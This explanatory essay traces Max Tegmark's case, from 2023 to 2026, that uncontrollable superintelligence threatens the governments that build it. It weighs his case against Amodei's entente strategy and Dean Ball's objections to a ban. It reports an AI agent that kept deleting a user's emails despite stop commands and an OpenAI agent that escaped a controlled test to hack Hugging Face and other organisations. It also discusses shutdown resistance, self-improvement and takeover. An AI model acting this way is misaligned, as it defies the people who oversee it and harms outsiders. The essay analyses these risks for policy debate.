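# Max Tegmark's case that uncontrollable superintelligence is a national security threat

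## Background: the race to AGI and how Tegmark took his warning to Washington

Max Tegmark is a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who researches AI, and he is co-founder and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI is a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm through policy research, advocacy, grants and open letters. Since 2023 Tegmark has been telling American lawmakers that national security depends on not building AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. At first he warned that such a system would weaken the United States. By 2026 he was warning that it would overthrow the US government, and that the Chinese government had just as much to fear from it.

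### Terms and the idea of a race

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say their goal is to build it.

Alignment means giving an AI system goals that match what people intend, and making sure it keeps them. Loss of control means people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, gave a small example at a Capitol Hill panel in 2026; the transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. A researcher at Meta had asked an AI agent, a program that takes actions by itself, to clean up an email inbox. The agent started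 deleting all the emails and kept going while the researcher repeatedly told it to stop. Krueger is concerned about a system with much more ability and authority, which might resist shutdown because it cannot reach its goal if it is switched off. He said researchers do not yet know how to align such systems reliably.

The race to AGI is the idea that the United States and China are competing to build AGI first and that the winner gains a decisive advantage. If that is right, an American slowdown would give China that advantage. Outcompeting China has broad support in both parties, as Axios (2025) observed, at a time when neither the Trump administration nor Congress planned much regulation of the AI industry. The idea also assumes that whoever builds AGI will be able to use it, which Tegmark disputes.

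### The 2023 statement to the Senate

Tegmark was already well known for urging a slowdown in AI development when he addressed senators in the autumn of 2023. Earlier that year, FLI had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. By his count, more than 30,000 people signed it. On 24 October he submitted written testimony to the AI Insight Forum, a Senate event that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hosted. The day's theme was innovation, and Tegmark spent much of his testimony arguing that innovation does not require the most dangerous systems.

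Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, sorted AI into three classes:

- Narrow systems perform one specific task or work in one domain.
- Controllable general-purpose systems handle a wide range of tasks, with general proficiency up to that of the brightest people and perhaps beyond it in some domains.
- Uncontrollable systems, which he equated with superintelligence, far exceed people across virtually all cognitive tasks, so that "by definition" people can neither understand nor effectively control them.

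If superintelligence is uncontrollable "by definition", nobody has to show that a vastly more capable machine would in fact escape control. Tegmark gave the senators little argument that it would, beyond noting that researchers could not yet reliably explain or predict the behaviour of existing models. FLI has since defined superintelligence by its abilities alone, which leaves open whether it could be controlled.

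Tegmark wrote that even if the United States "won" the race to AGI, it would risk its social stability, its security and possibly the human species. He argued that the haphazard spread of ever more powerful systems would probably leave America at "a substantial geopolitical disadvantage", with discord at home and a lower quality of life. He cited social media as a precedent, because its poorly understood recommendation algorithms had favoured polarising and fabricated content and foreign adversaries had then exploited them against Americans. The danger to the state he described in 2023 was therefore mostly that hostile powers would take advantage of a divided country. He also raised human extinction, but as a danger to everyone, and did not write that the AI itself would remove the government.

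His main request was a licensing system modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers of highly capable general-purpose AI, or of narrow AI for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, would have to pass an independent audit and obtain a licence before deployment. The burden of proof would fall on the developer. Uncontrollable AI would get no licence even for development, at least until there was absolute certainty that sufficient protocols were in place to keep it in check. He also wanted developers to register large training runs and large acquisitions of computing hardware, and to meet cybersecurity standards to stop anyone from turning America's strongest systems against it.

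Tegmark answered senators' worries about stifling an industry with the example of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that better oversight could probably have prevented it. The United States authorised no new nuclear plants for the next three decades, so in his view weak regulation had hurt the industry more than strong regulation would have.

### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

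A year later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended close to the opposite. It released its annual report on 19 November 2024 with 32 recommendations, and MeriTalk reported that AGI topped the list. The commissioners wanted Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). The Manhattan Project was the secret programme that built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War.

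The commissioners defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human capabilities across all cognitive domains, and said these would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". That definition sets a minimum level of capability but no maximum, so it includes superintelligence. The programme could therefore have built what Tegmark had asked senators not to license.

Tegmark (2024) replied the next day in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, calling an AGI race "a suicide race", which both sides lose if either finishes, and describing the proposal as a growing threat to US national security. (That year he made a related case in an essay against the entente strategy, the proposal that a coalition of democracies gain and keep a lead in powerful AI, then offer others its benefits in return for cooperation.) His argument had changed in two ways since his Senate testimony. He now saw the AI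 itself as the threat to the country, since it might end up in charge of critical infrastructure, including nuclear and financial systems. He had also lowered the level of ability at which he considered AI uncontrollable. In 2023 he still counted a general-purpose system about as able as the brightest people as controllable, but now he treated anything better than humans at general problem-solving as beyond control, on the ground that it could improve itself.

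The Commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, and one of its members, Michael Kuiken, were still discussing the recommendation the following February, when they spoke to Axios.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI next released a petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), on 22 October 2025. Its single sentence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be done safely and controllably.

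The condition about science resembles the no-licence rule of 2023 but is less strict, since Tegmark had then asked for absolute certainty. Under the condition about the public, even a superintelligence that every expert considered safe would stay forbidden for as long as the public did not want it. The sentence includes no country or means of enforcement, which leaves open how a ban would bind China or anyone else.

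FLI did not lead with national security either. Its short context note listed security risks among several concerns, including economic obsolescence, the loss of civil liberties and human extinction. A few days later, in an interview that The World published as *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, Tegmark talked about tigers in zoos, his two-year-old son's future and the unfairness of leaving such a decision to "unelected tech nerds", but did not raise national security.

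The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had organised an earlier statement on extinction risk, counted over 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later reported almost 65,000, including seven former members of Congress from both parties. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Two signatories highlighted by CyberScoop had particular authority on defence: Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

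Mullen and Rice endorsed a conditional prohibition, which a person could support out of concern for jobs, civil liberties or human survival. Their signatures do not commit them to the view that superintelligence would overthrow the state that built it. Their support does show that a ban is a respectable position among people who have held the country's most senior security posts, which was much less obvious in 2023.

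### Capitol Hill in 2026

In a late February 2026 interview summarised by AIChief, Tegmark said that superintelligence was a national security threat, not an asset. He argued that Beijing would not tolerate a Chinese company building something that could overthrow the government, and that the American government faced the same risk. He expected the US national security community to recognise superintelligence as a threat before long.

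Two months later he made the argument at the Capitol, where Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, convened a panel on the evening of 29 April 2026. It ran for about 75 minutes and was livestreamed to the public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Tegmark and Krueger spoke alongside two Chinese scholars who joined online: Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Xue's institute at Tsinghua, the Institute for AI International Governance (2026), dates the panel 30 April because it was already morning in Beijing.

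Before the event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for including scientists from China. Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). Bessent wrote online that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

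Tegmark was gloomier than he had been in 2023. That year he told senators that his students at MIT were making "incredible strides" in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, though much remained to be done. In the later transcript that Pekingnology published, he said he had decided to leave the field. He thought companies were much closer to building something people could lose control over than researchers were to understanding it. He put the risk of ending civilisation "as we know it" at well above 20% if development went ahead without regulation.

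Near the end of the evening, Tegmark said that whoever reached superintelligence first would be the one to lose control of it, and that "our government doesn't want to be overthrown". He suspected that the Chinese government didn't either. Both Chinese panellists supported international action on AI safety, though neither represented the Chinese government.

Sanders next invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September, where Tegmark, Hinton and Ajeya Cotra would explain the dangers of AI, according to *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026). Cotra was one of the independent researchers who had investigated a recent incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In his letter to colleagues, Sanders also cited a post by Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic and had also worked at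 OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of not taking the dangers seriously. As *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) pointed out, no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme. The schedule therefore gave the companies no chance to reply.

After the briefing, Tegmark told Fox News Digital that he thought lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously and that he wanted an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He had proposed this remedy to the Senate three years earlier, and it had changed much less since then than his account of the threat.

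Within a week, on 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and set up a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again called for a ban. He spoke of an "unprecedented threat" to US institutions and of dangers to jobs, privacy, democracy, children's well-being and the future of humanity, according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. His case for a ban is much broader than the one Tegmark has been making to the national security community.

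## Tegmark's argument that superintelligence threatens the government that builds it

Tegmark's argument to security officials asks them to care about much less than Sanders does. Even an official whose only concern is keeping the US government in power should oppose superintelligence, he argues, because it would overthrow that government. He set this out most fully in October 2024 in an essay on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who follow AI risk. The title of Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) comes from slang for false hope, in this case the hope that someone will learn to control AGI in time. He made much of the same case the next month in his reply to the commission that wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI. Together the two pieces give this argument:

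1. AGI could improve itself. An AI at least as good as people at every cognitive task would also be at least as good at AI research, so it could design its own successors.
2. Companies are closer to building AGI than anyone is to knowing how to control it.
3. A race takes away both the time and the incentive to solve that problem.
4. So the winner of the race loses control of what it has built, and the AI overthrows the winner's government along with the loser's.

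### From self-improvement to overthrow

The idea that AI could improve itself goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, added that human researchers take years to produce each new generation of technology, while machines working without them might take weeks or hours. Tegmark treats AGI as nearly as dangerous as superintelligence because he expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence.

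Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, challenged this in a late 2025 debate with Tegmark on the podcast Doom Debates. The transcript is in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball said that every general-purpose technology helps to improve itself. People used iron to make more and better iron, and they use computers to design computers, yet none of these loops ever accelerated out of control. Tegmark replied that people had always been part of the loop and had slowed it down. Without them, he expected something like the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb. His answer explains why the history of iron is not very reassuring, but it does not establish how fast an AI could improve. Such a system would still need chips, electricity and time to run experiments, and he did not estimate how much these needs would slow it.

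Tegmark's argument requires AGI to arrive before anyone can control it, but not necessarily soon. In *The Hopium Wars* he wrote that disaster could be avoided either by finding a way to control something much smarter than people, or by giving it goals that match human goals and making sure it keeps them as it improves itself. He thought most of what companies called alignment did neither, because it trained language models not to say bad things rather than not to want bad things. He compared this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to be a language model connected to long-term memory, databases and other software, and he considered research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive.

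A race would make this worse. Tegmark wrote that if the West pursued the entente strategy, China would almost certainly race too, and both would cut corners on safety. In his reply to the commission, he added that competitors would have "every incentive to cede decisions and power to the AI itself". A government could therefore also lose power without any attack, by gradually handing authority to AI for fear that its rival would do so first, until it had little left.

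A machine that nobody controls might have no interest in governing anybody, but Tegmark argues that it could still come into conflict with people without malice, because almost any open-ended goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and gathers resources. He gave an example in an October 2026 interview with the science communicator Brian Keating, according to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026). Suppose superintelligent robots decide to cover California with data centres and want to demolish the houses there. If the residents resist, the robots may treat them as an obstacle and justify whatever they do next as self-defence. The example assumes that the robots' goals leave no room for the residents, which is what alignment researchers are trying to prevent, so the argument still depends on the claim that superintelligence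 can't be controlled.

### Suicide race or arms race

A country that is behind in an arms race has a reason to speed up, because the winner will be better off than the loser. But in a suicide race, which both sides lose, the country gains nothing by catching up, and its best hope is that both it and its rival stop.

In April 2023, when people objected that a six-month pause would help China, Tegmark wrote that the only winner of the AI race would be "it", meaning the AI. In the summer of 2026, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI is going to win". In the interview published as Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark answered that whoever builds superintelligence first "will lose and take the rest of the world with them".

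Whether the contest to build AGI is a "suicide race" depends on whether researchers have solved control by the time someone builds it. If they have, the first country to build AGI could use it, and the contest would be an ordinary arms race. The label describes what follows if control fails and is not evidence that it will.

A commenter under the essay suspected that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a supporter of the entente strategy, thought permanent authoritarian rule was much more likely than an AI catastrophe unless somebody acted to prevent it. Tegmark replied that even someone with that view would be "crazy" to build AGI without a convincing plan to keep control of it, and that the same was true for China. He expected the United States and China to keep developing more powerful AI that they could control, while nuclear deterrence continued to discourage each from trying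 to conquer the other.

### Two races with China

By late 2025 Tegmark was making this argument to Washington by distinguishing between two races with China. He told Ball that people were confusing them. One is for economic, technological and military dominance, and a country wins it by building powerful tools it can control. The other is to be the first to release a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control. He praised the AI Action Plan for describing the race for dominance well and for never mentioning superintelligence.

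Tegmark's argument lets him agree with most of what a China hawk wants. He accepts that America needs big data centres. He told the commission that AI tools could strengthen American industry, science and defence and "reinforce U.S leadership for generations to come". He does not object to today's military AI either, since commanders do not want to lose control of their own technology. He opposes one kind of product, uncontrollable superintelligence, and he argues from the hawk's own goal of dominance, which a country cannot achieve with a system that does not obey it.

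However, the two races may involve the same models. One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* asked where o1 belonged, then a new OpenAI model trained to reason through problems at length. Nobody could give confident, quantified safety guarantees for it, let alone for its successors, and calling it a mere tool seemed "a bit of a stretch". If such models belong to the race Tegmark wants to stop, the United States would have to give up much of what it is competing with, but if they belong to the race he supports, the country could reach superintelligence by gradually improving its tools.

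In the same debate, Tegmark imagined how an official who keeps a list of countries that threaten the United States would react to Amodei's talk of having "a country of geniuses in a data center" by 2027. The official would wonder whether to add that country to the list. In Tegmark's view, it makes no difference to national security whether a foreign power or an AI overthrows the government. He said he knew a growing number of people in national security who were beginning to see superintelligence as a threat, and that loss of control had been central for Mike Mullen, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, when Mullen signed the superintelligence statement.

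In January 2026, Amodei went almost as far, asking readers to imagine 50 million people appearing in the world, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman. He wrote that a competent security official would probably call this the "single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). Tegmark and Amodei agree about the danger but disagree about whether to build superintelligence, which would be an enormous asset to Washington if it reliably obeyed. Tegmark had noted in 2024 that Amodei and other supporters of the entente strategy accepted that smarter-than-human AI could take over, and merely predicted that they would not lose control of it.

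### Tool AI and safety standards

Tegmark's alternative is to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He thinks such tools can deliver almost everything people want from AI, and that AGI would not add enough to justify the risk. He wrote that good AGI will be worth the wait if it takes another couple of decades.

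National safety standards, much like the licensing system Tegmark had proposed to the Senate, would determine which systems are permitted. The standards would be tiered, as they are for drugs. Translation software would face very few requirements, an AI that designs DNA would face more, and the most powerful general systems would face the strictest.

Ball had objected that nobody could define superintelligence well enough to ban it in law. Tegmark replied that the law could instead list the harms that society refuses to accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require each company to show that its system would not cause them. He offered to start with one "very light" requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case before launch that its system will not overthrow the US government.

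Critics often ask Tegmark to explain how a superintelligence would take over, but he does not think the burden of proof is on him. He cites thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. Its makers did not foresee the harm, and he doubts that anyone could easily have explained the mechanism in advance. Testing can still catch such a harm if companies have to look for side effects in general. He expects the same requirement to change how AI companies spend their money, because a company that could not sell AGI without solving control would have a strong reason to work on it. By his rough estimate, the leading AI companies devote about 1% of their budgets to safety, much less than drug companies spend on clinical trials.

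He also wants the risk quantified. In *The Hopium Wars* he wrote that jet engines have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour and that the risk of a reactor meltdown is below 0.0001% per year. A year later, in the debate with Ball, he gave the legal limit for reactors as one meltdown in 10,000 years, which is a hundred times less strict. Either figure is more practical than the absolute certainty he had asked the Senate to require in 2023. But the essay gives no equivalent figure for AGI, and it is hard to say what the figure should be when an accident could end the government or the human species.

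Tegmark argued that approval before sale would not be enough for AGI. He pointed out that safety rules for research that could start a pandemic already cover development as well as deployment, and he put potentially uncontrollable AGI in the same category. By 2026 he had singled out a specific practice, telling Democracy Now! that there had to be a red line against recursive self-improvement, in which one version of an AI builds the next with no people involved.

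Tegmark acknowledged to Ball that his standards would noticeably slow the race for superintelligence, because nobody could yet make a safety case for it, while other AI progress would speed up. Until someone works out how to control superintelligence, the licensing system he describes would have much the same effect as the prohibition he campaigns for.

### Can anyone control it?

Tegmark's argument depends on how likely control is to fail. He told Ball that his MIT group had calculated that one leading approach to controlling superintelligence would fail more than 90% of the time, even in its most optimistic scenario. He then put the chance of losing control at "definitely over 90%" if companies may legally launch superintelligence without approval. The calculation alone cannot support that estimate, because another method, or several together, might do better. Ball put the risk of an AI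 catastrophe at around 0.01%.

The more modest claim that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence has better support. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces a September 2026 post by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the work was not clearly on track. An employee of a leading AI company has little to gain from admitting this. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, which is alarming but could still be far below Tegmark's figure.

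In 2024 Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling or aligning a hybrid AGI. He did not accept that a company might have a secret plan. He argued that a company with a plan should want its rivals to have it too, because if it lost the race, it would be better off with a rival's AGI under control than with one that took over the Earth. Several people took up the challenge in the comments.

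One commenter, who posts as Noosphere89, proposed training a system on large artificial datasets that illustrate human values, before or while it becomes highly capable, so that it never reaches superhuman ability with the wrong goals. Tegmark replied that the plan contained no theorems, proofs or even quantitative limits on risk. He thought it would be crazy to launch AGI without such limits when society insists on them for aeroplanes, especially since a superhuman mind might search for weaknesses in its safeguards. Noosphere89 answered that formal proofs of AGI safety were out of reach and unnecessary, because several imperfect safeguards could give enough confidence if each caught some of what the others missed.

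Another commenter observed that no industry proves its products safe; companies offer arguments, calculations and evidence. This is a fair point and fits Tegmark's own examples, since an engine's failure rate is not mathematically proved. Tegmark's warning about an AI that looks for weaknesses is harder to answer. Layers of protection work best when they fail for unrelated reasons, but such an AI could find a way to make them all fail together. Engineers have no long record of such failures for estimating the odds.

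Other commenters said that plans already existed. One named two published proposals, *The Checklist* and *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. Tegmark replied to a different part of that comment, about whether the public should vote on humanity's replacement, and did not discuss the proposals. Another commenter suggested making AI agents built on language models compare the likely results of any major action with their current goals and a written code of ethics, and repeatedly reminding them of those goals and of their identity as helpful, cautious assistants. This commenter agreed that a plan is only the start of a safety case and that nobody should launch such a system without careful testing, but concluded, "It's not clearly a suicide race."

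This is a serious problem for the argument as Tegmark states it. Untested plans do not refute his claim that control is unsolved today. But his conclusion is about what will happen when somebody builds superintelligence, and it holds only if the plans fail. If they might work, whoever builds it first risks ruin but is not certain to suffer it, and a government that is frightened enough of its rival may take that risk.

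Another objection is that governments might want to build AGI just to study it. One commenter imagined a team planning to test a dangerous system in a sealed laboratory and release it only once it was under control. Warnings about the danger would make the team more eager to examine its own copy before an enemy had one, unless it also believed the system could escape from the laboratory. Ball similarly argued in the debate that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Tegmark did not respond to the laboratory argument under the essay, although his demand for rules on development would cover such a project.

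The incident that Cotra investigated has since given him some evidence. An OpenAI agent was supposed to be in a controlled test. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the agent spent four and a half days on its task, hacked its way onto the open internet and then broke into four other organisations, including Hugging Face. He called the incident a canary in the coal mine and acknowledged that it had caused no enormous harm. A leading company failed to contain a system far weaker than superintelligence. One failed test does not prove that no laboratory could hold a dangerous AI, but anyone who plans to study AGI safely has to explain why their laboratory would do better.

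The last objection came from a commenter, Gordon, who asked about the many arguments that tool AI is no safer than other kinds. Tegmark answered that he had defined tool AI as controllable, so a system without a quantitative guarantee of control would fail the standards and stay off the market. Gordon found this confusing because most people would take a "tool" to be something like a hammer, which does nothing on its own, whereas Tegmark's definition could include an AI that acts independently as long as someone can control it. Gordon said that, read this way, the proposal amounted to "build AI safely" without enough detail to act on. Another commenter thought it begged the question, since it is easy to show that people can control AlphaFold, which works in a very narrow field, but much harder to show it for a general assistant that manages someone's daily life.

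Tegmark's definition works as a rule for regulators, because an inspector can refuse a licence to any system that fails the test without knowing in advance which systems will pass. It is much weaker as a forecast, because his promise that tool AI can deliver nearly all the benefits people hope for is true only if the most useful systems turn out to be controllable.

A commenter named Tamsin warned that even a harmless "superassistant" would write world-ending code if a user asked it to help build an AI that nobody controls. Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would presumably ban unrestricted superassistants and allow more limited ones. He asked Tamsin what standards to propose, adding that many politicians would like to know.

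## The case for staying ahead of China and the objections to a ban

Those politicians also hear warnings that if America holds back, an authoritarian China will build the most powerful AI first. Some of the people giving these warnings agree with Tegmark that superintelligence could escape control, but they fear a world run by a dictator with AI at least as much.

### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

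Dario Amodei proposed the entente strategy in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty, but he saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy. Autocrats depend on propaganda and surveillance, and AI seems likely to make both much more effective. He concluded that democracies needed the upper hand when powerful AI arrived.

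Under Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority (the "stick") and would share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support (the "carrot"), much as the United States shared civilian nuclear technology under its Atoms for Peace programme in the 1950s. Eventually its worst adversaries would be so isolated that they would be better off accepting the same bargain than fighting a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped the result would be an "eternal 1991", with democracies as dominant as they were when the Soviet Union collapsed. He admitted that this would be very difficult.

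Amodei explained his fear of the alternative more fully in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Dictators currently need people to carry out their orders, he argued, and most people are only willing to be so cruel. A government that could use AI instead would not face that limit. It could read everyone's communications, find disloyalty before it spread and send armed drones after dissidents. If only one country had such AI, he thought, a war against it would be like a war between mice and humans.

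Tegmark expects nuclear weapons to keep deterring conquest, but Amodei was not sure they would. He worried that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. Because each generation of AI can help build the next, the leader might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. He also worried that even under a balance of power, each bloc could repress its own population indefinitely.

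Someone with these fears might still choose to race despite the danger. Suppose that whoever builds superintelligence first has a 30% chance of losing control of it, and that China will carry on whatever America does. If America stops, the world faces a 30% chance of an uncontrolled AI and a 70% chance of one that obeys Beijing. If America races and wins, the risk of losing control is the same, but there is a 70% chance that the AI obeys a democracy instead. If the risk is Tegmark's 90%, racing gains much less but is still the better choice. That conclusion changes if China would stop too, or if the race makes losing control much more likely.

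In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argued that the entente strategy was against US national security interests, regardless of one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He also reported that some people privately called the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". Amodei's version of the strategy depends on adversaries eventually accepting a bargain, but a government that thinks its rival wants to crush it has a strong reason to race harder first.

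They also disagree about how likely an AI is to turn on its makers. Amodei wrote in January that misalignment was a real risk, but not inevitable or even probable from first principles. The usual argument is that an AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei objected that this assumes a machine single-mindedly pursuing one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text. This weakens the case for certain disaster, but humanlike motives can still be dangerous. Amodei himself worried that a model might imitate the rebellious AIs of science fiction or take a moral idea to a murderous extreme. He thought humanity's odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully.

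### Amodei's position by late 2026

Amodei still supported the entente strategy in another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny adversaries access to them, along with tighter controls on chip exports. *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published by his company, Anthropic, makes a similar case. It credits export controls and the innovation of American and allied companies for the democracies' substantial lead in computing power, and argues that their main task now is to avoid squandering it.

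In September 2026, he changed his view of speed, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. His second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

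In 2023, when FLI asked for a pause, Amodei thought it made little sense. Models were then too weak to deceive or manipulate people significantly, so he compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have, and that democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

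Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had also delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He believed that AI could be built safely and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed otherwise.

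This brings Amodei much closer to Tegmark, who also wants a red line against recursive self-improvement. They still disagree about what to do while nobody knows whether superintelligence can be controlled. Tegmark would forbid it until its makers can show that it is safe, while Amodei would continue carefully unless he became convinced that it could not be made safe.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarised Amodei's answer to worries about China as saying that America has other ways to slow China down and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agreed, though he thought Anthropic's safety standards were woefully inadequate.

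Whether America can slow down enough to be safe and still stay ahead of China depends on how long alignment takes. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he thought such a slowdown would probably require an agreement with China. He wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. If China insisted on racing anyway, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland takes the danger about as seriously as Tegmark does, but his plan allows for China not cooperating.

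### The Trump administration and "whoever wins"

President Trump has argued the point less fully than Amodei, but his view matters more. He made his July 2026 remark about whoever wins with AI when reporters asked him about the OpenAI hack and calls for regulation. According to Democracy Now!, he told them that AI was "bigger than the internet ever was" and that America was leading China "by a lot". He said he did not want to restrict American companies so much that the country suddenly came second, and that China had virtually no controls.

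This view has serious arguments behind it. AI already matters for cyberattacks, weapons and economic growth, and a country that falls behind in all three will have trouble defending itself or setting terms for other countries. Restrictions are also easier to impose than to undo, and they would set America back even if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. A large lead also helps those who favor caution, because a country that is far ahead has more time to slow down.

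Tegmark replied that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose. He based this on a comparison with zoos, where humans are outside the cages because the smarter species tends to dominate. He also called China a red herring and said that it had cracked down harder on its AI companies than America had. The zoo comparison explains why a smarter species might take over, but animals did not design humans or choose what humans would want, whereas AI developers have at least some influence over their systems.

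Trump was talking about AI in general and Tegmark about superintelligence, so both could be right. America could need to stay ahead of China in AI it can control and to avoid building AI it can't. These goals conflict when a safety rule slows a company down. Trump said that his administration was "looking at controls" and had to be careful "in both ways", but he treated every restriction as something that might help China.

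That September, he posted about "whoever wins" again on Truth Social. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, cited the posts approvingly in arguing against Amodei's proposal. But the administration has not opposed every precaution. By late November the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei's second essay, advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The White House had evidently begun to take superintelligence more seriously since its 2025 AI Action Plan, but supervising companies while they build it is very different from a ban.

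### Dean Ball's objections to a ban

Dean Ball helped write that plan, but competition with China was not his main argument against a ban. In their 2025 debate, he told Tegmark that slowing down while others did not would be a very big disadvantage. He also said he did not really know what losing the AI race to China meant, and that China becoming the dominant technological power would be bad but was not his nightmare. He was more worried about what a ban would do within the United States.

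His main objection was that a law would have to define superintelligence, and any definition would probably cover systems people want. He imagined a model that had solved the unsolved problems in mathematics, advanced many sciences and become better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by roughly 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous. He feared that in practice lawmakers would allow GPT-6 and ban GPT-7 because it seemed too scary.

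Tegmark answered that the law need define only unacceptable harms. He said FLI's statement was deliberately vague, because people usually agree broadly that something should be illegal before experts work out the legal definitions. He also pointed to a paper he had written with Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others that defined AGI precisely enough to score models against it. By that definition, GPT-4 was 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 was 57%.

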